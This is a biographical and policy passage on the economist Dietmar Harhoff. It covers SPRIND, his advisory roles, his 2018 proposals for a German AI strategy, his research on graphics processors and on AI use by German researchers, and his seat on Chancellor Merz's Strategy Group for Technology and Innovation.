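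SPRIND has since run competitions in several fields and backed larger projects, including a wind turbine in Brandenburg more than 300 metres tall, designed to reach stronger winds. Jano Costard, who worked in EFI's office on the 2018 and 2019 reports, took charge of the competitions. The agency's purpose, however, was to create new markets, and these activities do not show whether it has done so. A flagship project that began in 2020 would have finished its funded phase only around 2025, so even a successful one would have had little time to change a market.

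In 2019, EFI asked the public not to treat failed projects as a failure of SPRIND, and not to judge the agency too soon. Anyone running a programme that backs risky projects can make the same argument, so earlier signs of success matter, such as whether SPRIND stops weak projects and whether private investors put money into the strong ones.

The commission still regards the problem as unsolved. EFI's *Für ein innovativeres Europa* (2026) discusses how to make disruptive innovations possible across Europe. In 2018, under Harhoff, the commission had supported a European agency for radical innovation but wanted it outside EU structures, which it considered already too complicated.

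### Other advisory posts

In 2004 Harhoff also joined the economics ministry's scientific advisory board, a group of academics who write opinions on economic policy in general. The Innovation Dialogue gave him more direct access to the government, and on SPRIND, a conversation there achieved more than EFI's annual complaints about cautious funding had.

He also served on the European Patent Office's Economic and Scientific Advisory Board, where his research on oppositions and patent thickets was relevant. He co-founded the German Accelerator, which helps German start-ups enter foreign markets. The programme deals with a problem EFI described repeatedly, namely that German start-ups find it hardest to raise money when they need to grow.

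### One ministry for research and innovation

In January 2025, a month before the federal election, Harhoff called for combining research and innovation in a single ministry. The research ministry had long funded most of the science, while the economics ministry ran many of the programmes for companies, so responsibility for an idea could pass from one to the other just as it was ready to move beyond research. SPRIND was initially under both ministries.

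A merger also has drawbacks, however. Officials would spend months on reorganisation, and EFI had complained in 2019 that the last two governments had lost time at the start of their terms. Basic research might suffer in a ministry that has to show quick economic results. Responsibility for innovation would also remain partly divided, because energy, defence and digital policy all involve innovation and can't all go into one ministry. The alternative is better coordination, and EFI had praised the government in 2019 for a new group of senior officials from different ministries.

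The government that took office in May 2025 partly adopted this approach. It created a ministry for research, technology and space under Dorothee Bär, but kept a separate economics ministry and added a new one for digital affairs.

### The engineers' Innovation Council

In April 2026 Harhoff joined the new Innovation Council of the VDI, the Association of German Engineers. Its eight members include the economist Veronika Grimm and Melanie Maas-Brunner, a former chief technology officer of the chemical company BASF. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Dietmar Harhoff on the VDI Innovation Council* (2026) sets out five demands, which are the council's and not Harhoff's alone:

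- a long-term innovation strategy that doesn't change with every election
- faster procedures and less regulation, with more room for real-world trials
- more long-term investment, so that companies grow in Germany and don't only invent there
- better education and retraining to reduce the shortage of skilled workers
- targeted support for key technologies such as AI, microelectronics, biotechnology and robotics

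Few people would oppose the demand for better education, but the other demands are more open to dispute. Voters may elect a government because they want different priorities, so a strategy can outlast elections only if several parties support it. The council also wants Germany to stop adding national requirements to EU rules. Some of these additions are pointless, but others protect workers or the environment, and it is hard to decide which to drop.

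The demand for key technologies is also in tension with EFI's 2018 advice that the state should support research on major social problems without favouring particular technologies, since officials can easily back the wrong one. The two positions are compatible if the chosen technologies are useful across many industries, as AI and microelectronics are. EFI welcomed support for technologies of this kind in 2019. The case for favouring a technology is weaker if it mainly serves one industry.

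The council's demands are also harder to check than EFI's used to be. In its *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2017* (2017), EFI proposed that by 2025 Germany should have at least three universities among the world's top thirty and raise its venture capital from 0.027 to 0.06 percent of GDP. The council's five demands contain no figures or deadlines, so a government could claim to be meeting all of them while changing very little.

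## Positions and research on artificial intelligence

Harhoff published his most detailed plan for German AI policy in May 2018, while the federal government was preparing a national strategy. China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030, and France had published a long report on AI that March. In *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) thought the German debate was too narrow because it dealt mainly with ethics, regulation and research grants. They wanted the government to build an AI ecosystem, their term for the network of researchers, companies, investors, data and computing power in which people develop AI.

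The Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank where Harhoff has been a trustee since 2014, published the paper. Five of the seven outside experts who helped the four authors ran or invested in technology companies. They knew the business well but also had an interest in some of the proposals, such as more public venture capital for AI.

### Why an ecosystem

The authors mainly argued that nobody could predict how AI research would develop over the next five to ten years. Their example was deep learning, which trains neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple calculating units, on large amounts of data. Its success came as a surprise, once large datasets and graphics processors had made it practical. A government that had backed only one approach beforehand could easily have chosen the wrong one. They therefore wanted different approaches to compete for public money,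 with enough funding for researchers to pursue the most promising ones seriously.

They also saw an ecosystem as the best way to stop researchers leaving for American companies. A well-paid professorship may bring one person back to Germany, but that person also needs colleagues, computing power and companies to work with. But almost any policy can count as good for the ecosystem, so the concept doesn't help a minister decide whether the next €10 million should go to schools, chips or start-ups.

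Harhoff and his co-authors estimated that the federal government was spending about €27 million a year on AI research, enough to pay roughly 335 researchers. The four-year total of €107 million was less than the €131 million that a single Canadian centre, Toronto's Vector Institute, had raised from public and private sources. But the German figure excluded spending by the states, and Baden-Württemberg alone was putting €100 million into its Cyber Valley research network. They acknowledged that nobody had comparable figures for other countries, and that they only suspected Germany of spending less than Britain and France.

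Their proposals covered most stages between school and the stock market:

- a programme to bring 100 researchers back from abroad, with priority for AI and other strategic fields
- AI courses in science, engineering and humanities degrees, and earlier teaching about data in schools
- training for "AI architects", who would connect technical staff with the rest of a company, because many AI projects never got past a pilot
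- subsidised laboratories where small and medium-sized companies could try out AI cheaply
- more venture capital, and better conditions for start-ups to stay independent instead of selling early to foreign companies

Harhoff and his co-authors also insisted on measurable targets, so that everyone could see where the strategy was falling behind. They suggested tracking the number and quality of AI patents, papers at leading conferences, venture capital, new companies and the top researchers who moved to Germany. Including quality was sensible, given Harhoff's earlier findings on counting patents. But they set no target values or dates, although EFI had done so for other goals a year earlier.

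### Data and computing power

Harhoff and colleagues did not think Germany could beat China and the United States in a race to collect the most data, partly because EU data protection law is stricter. They recommended using data from industrial machines, improving data quality and developing AI that can learn from few examples. They also recommended using synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones.

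Companies could pool their data too, but they need a reason to take part. Ten machine builders, for example, might each predict breakdowns better with the others' sensor data. But if every company can download the data without contributing any, each will prefer to keep its own, and the pool stays empty. The authors proposed a reciprocity rule, under which only companies that supply data may use the pool. Credit agencies have worked this way for decades. The rule could exclude start-ups, which may have no data to offer. The authors also warned that competitors might use a pool to coordinate prices and that a dominant company might gain most from it. They suggested charging large companies more.

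They even objected to the rule that public bodies should give away their data, because it lets very large companies use the data for free and gives public bodies little reason to prepare it well. Harhoff's later paper on data commons was much more favourable to free access, although it dealt mainly with people who gain from giving information away.

European companies already rented American graphics processors through cloud services. The authors saw no problem with this as long as the service remained available and affordable, but a recent case had shown how access could end. In April 2018 the United States had stopped exports of American chips and other components to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, over violations of sanctions on Iran. President Trump then linked the ban to his trade dispute with China. The authors considered the EU very vulnerable to this kind of pressure. They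 wanted the strategy to secure long-term access to the best hardware but did not say how.

### AI as cheap prediction

The government published its strategy in November 2018, and Harhoff responded to it in a speech at a research summit on AI. The text is undated, but he spoke as EFI chair, so he must have given the speech before he left that post in April 2019. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Harhoff called for a less emotional debate and suggested calling AI systems "prediction machines", a term he took from three economists in Toronto.

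A prediction here can be any conclusion a machine draws from data, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. AI has made predictions much cheaper, so people use more of them, and the skills that complement them become more valuable. For example, if checking each scan costs a hospital a few cents, it will probably order more scans, and it will then need more doctors to decide on treatment.

Harhoff told the summit that there was no scientific basis for expecting a catastrophe in the labour market. Following the American economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, he described a race between technology and education, in which education determines how productively people can work with AI and how well the labour market copes. In the more cautious 2018 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that nobody could seriously forecast the effect of AI on employment, and that many AI investors and researchers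 feared heavy job losses.

Harhoff's description of the technology is more dated. He said that AI still could not judge complex matters and was far from human intelligence. By late 2026, AI agents can write, run and correct software over long tasks with little help, and mathematicians use AI to work on new proofs. Their judgment still seems weaker, though, and people often have to check whether an agent has pursued the right question.

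This also affects the economic argument, because lower-cost prediction makes human judgment more valuable only while machines can't supply that judgment too. If they learn to, a hospital may need fewer doctors for each scan, and education will have to keep up with much faster technological change.

Harhoff quoted a typical estimate that AI would add about 10 percent, or €400 billion, to Germany's GDP by 2030, but warned that nobody could calculate the benefit exactly. In the foreword to its 2026 report, EFI described growth as weak and digitalisation as slow. This doesn't refute the estimate, since growth might have been even weaker without AI. But for it to prove right, most of the gain would have to come between 2026 and 2030.

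### Ethics, Europe and the missing money

EFI had recommended in its 2018 report that the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on AI, in which members of parliament would work with outside experts. The leaders of the governing parties' parliamentary groups had agreed to one by May, and the commission existed by the time of the speech. Harhoff welcomed it and listed questions he wanted society to discuss, including how to prevent discrimination and how to make decisions by algorithms understandable. He also warned that a world champion in ethics without technical ability was as questionable as a technical champion who ignored privacy. A country that only buys AI from abroad can regulate its use but has less say in how developers build it.

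Neither the speech nor the 2018 paper takes a position on severe risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI, and this omission is not evidence of Harhoff's view either way.

Harhoff thought it pointless to compare German spending with that of much larger countries, and wanted to judge Europe as a whole. He suggested a research centre modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which belongs to its member states rather than the EU, so that Britain, whose scientists were among Europe's strongest in AI, could take part after Brexit. Leading European researchers had proposed a similar network, ELLIS, in April 2018. It would also have been an organisation of member states, with €100 million in basic equipment for each site and up to €30 million a year to run it. But governments need time to agree on a joint laboratory, and Harhoff complained in the same speech that German policy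 was too slow. He said politicians had taken almost four years to notice the breakthroughs in machine learning by Geoffrey Hinton and others, whereas Google had hired Hinton's team within months.

He was most critical of the funding. The government had promised €3 billion for AI, which EFI considered adequate but not lavish. According to news reports just before the summit, only €500 million of this was new, and the rest would come from existing budgets. Harhoff asked which projects would lose the other €2.5 billion, and why the strategy didn't explain this. He warned that the government risked giving the impression of Potemkin villages. Even €500 million was a large sum compared with the €107 million in the 2018 paper, although the strategy also had to fund much besides research. His complaint was as much about honesty as about the amount, and it was fair, because moving money between budgets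 helps AI only at the expense of something else.

### EFI's diagnosis in 2026

EFI returned to AI, with a new chair and new members, in its *Report on Research, Innovation and Technological Performance in Germany* (2026). It found Germany relatively weak in AI and microelectronics, though less so in research than in developing and applying the technology. Its recommendations differ from Harhoff's mainly in how far they go. They include support for a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that companies can adapt.

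| | Harhoff and colleagues, 2018 | EFI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Germany took up machine learning too late | Research is strong, but Europe lags in building AI models and earning money from them |
| Computing power | Secure access to the best hardware | Provide 10 to 15 percent of the world's computing power in the EU within five years |
| Data protection | Keep to EU law, clarify it and watch its costs | Amend the law to make training foundation models easier |
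| Foreign technology | Accept American cloud services while they are available and affordable | Pay for European companies to develop an open-source foundation model together |

The clearest change is on data protection. In 2018, Harhoff and his co-authors wrote that Europe should adapt the technology to its values and laws, not the other way round, although they were willing to discuss changing costly rules that gave people little protection. EFI now wants to change the law for the sake of the technology. It also asks governments to become long-term customers of the open-source model, because a model needs continual improvement to stay competitive. This could sustain a useful European alternative, but it could also sustain a poor one, since governments with long-term commitments couldn't easily switch.

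According to both diagnoses, Germany is better at research than at turning it into products, and it needs more private investment. This agreement supports Harhoff's account of the problem. It does not show whether his remedies would have worked, because a country may fall behind either by ignoring good advice or by following advice that is too weak.

### Graphics processors and the rise of neural networks

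Harhoff later studied how the shift to neural networks affected different regions in *Scientific Paradigms, Graphics Processing Units and the Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, which he published in 2024 with his colleagues Stefano Baruffaldi and Anna-Sophie Liebender-Luc.

Until about 2012, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which people write rules for a computer to follow. Neural networks then took over, just as researchers began to run them successfully on graphics processors. Engineers had developed these chips to speed up complex graphics, mostly in video games. Drawing an image and training a neural network both require many simple calculations at once.

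Some regions therefore already had people with the right skills, acquired for another purpose. To find out whether this helped, the researchers collected data on AI publications, patents and start-ups in 2,088 urban areas worldwide from 2000 to 2020. They followed the same areas over time so they could compare places with and without these skills, before and after 2012. After 2012, expertise in graphics processors and neural networks had a strong effect on the growth of AI patents and start-ups.

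Cities with many chip experts, such as those in Silicon Valley, might have done well in any new technology. The researchers addressed this partly by using instrumental variables, the general method also used with the staffing lottery in Harhoff's patent study. The method works here only if the factor they used is unrelated to a city's other advantages. The abstract describes the effect as strong but doesn't give its size.

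If the finding holds, it supports the 2018 argument for a broad ecosystem, because no planner would have subsidised video game graphics to lead in AI. It also extends that paper's concern with hardware to skills, since renting processors gives a region computing power but not people who know how to use it well.

### Who uses AI in German research

Harhoff's other recent study of AI is about scientists' use of it. In June 2024, he and six co-authors invited all employees of the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society to take part in an anonymous survey. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, summarises the answers of 6,215 researchers, broadly representative of the two organisations. About 26 percent used AI tools at least once a day, and 22 percent never used them for work.

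Researchers were already using AI for central parts of their work, most commonly to test ideas, write code and draft papers. Half used it to work faster. About 69 percent expected it to transform or revolutionise their field within ten years. They were less sure about its effect on society, with 41 percent seeing more opportunities than risks and 22 percent seeing more risks.

The survey also tested how well people could use the tools. Respondents saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and had to write an instruction, or prompt, that would get a language model to identify it. The researchers ran each prompt up to ten times and counted it as successful if the model named the phenomenon at least once or suggested uploading the picture. Only 21 percent succeeded. People with training in prompting did much better, although the most interested people may have been the most likely to take a course.

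Women used AI for research less than men did. The institute's summary attributes this to familiarity with the tools and rules out ability or negative beliefs about AI. Women who did use the tools found them just as helpful as men did. The journal article's abstract describes the gap only as closely associated with familiarity. That caution is right, because a survey at one point in time can't establish whether familiarity led to use or resulted from it. Offering training to a random half of the staff would be a better test.

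Legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to using AI more, at 17.6 percent, just ahead of a lack of knowledge and a lack of suitable tools. About 59 percent wanted guidance from international bodies such as the EU, and 51 percent wanted it from their own organisation. These researchers were asking for clearer rules, whereas the VDI's Innovation Council has called for less regulation. The two demands are compatible if a few clear rules replace many vague ones. The survey's figures on use are probably out of date, because AI tools have improved so much since it was conducted in mid-2024.

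### AI councils and the Strategy Group

Harhoff joined the AI working group of the Max Planck Society's ethics council in 2019. Since December 2020 he has been a member of the Bavarian AI Council, which gives scientific advice to the state's AI agency, and his current term runs to the end of 2028. In December 2021 he joined an expert group that helps put UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI into practice, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. Two of these three posts are explicitly about ethics, although he has warned against relying on ethics alone.

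His most prominent current role is in the Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation, which brings together ministers and outside experts under Chancellor Friedrich Merz. The group first met on 6 November 2025 and discussed AI and defence. By late March 2026 it had met a second time and discussed both subjects again, along with ways to strengthen the German innovation system, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation Consults on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

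The German government calls the Strategiekreis für Technologie und Innovation its highest advisory body on technology and innovation policy. In *Arbeitsweise, Zusammensetzung und Ziele des „Strategiekreises für Technologie und Innovation“* (Lübcke, Müller and colleagues, 2026), the Greens in the Bundestag asked the government 33 questions about how the group works, including its members, its influence on funding and what it would tell parliament.

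The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) named eight outside members of the steering committee, including Harhoff, in a reply of the same title. The others include the president of the Fraunhofer Society, the president of the main industry association and the founder of the AI translation company DeepL. The Chancellery chooses the subjects, and the group meets when needed. It has no duty to report to the Bundestag. The government promised to inform parliament through its usual reports on technology policy, but argued that publishing all the group's internal papers would damage the confidentiality of its discussions.

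Because the Strategy Group's advice is confidential, advisers can criticise a minister more openly. But some members lead companies or associations that could gain from the policies under discussion, and outsiders can't check whether the advice favours them. Readers could compare the recommendations in EFI's public reports under Harhoff with what the government did, but they can't do this with his advice in the Strategy Group.

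Lübcke and colleagues also asked how the Strategy Group would measure its effect. The federal government pointed to national figures such as research spending, patents and new companies. These can show whether Germany is catching up in AI, but the government added that nobody can separate one advisory body's effect on them from other influences. Harhoff and his co-authors had proposed some of the same indicators in 2018.
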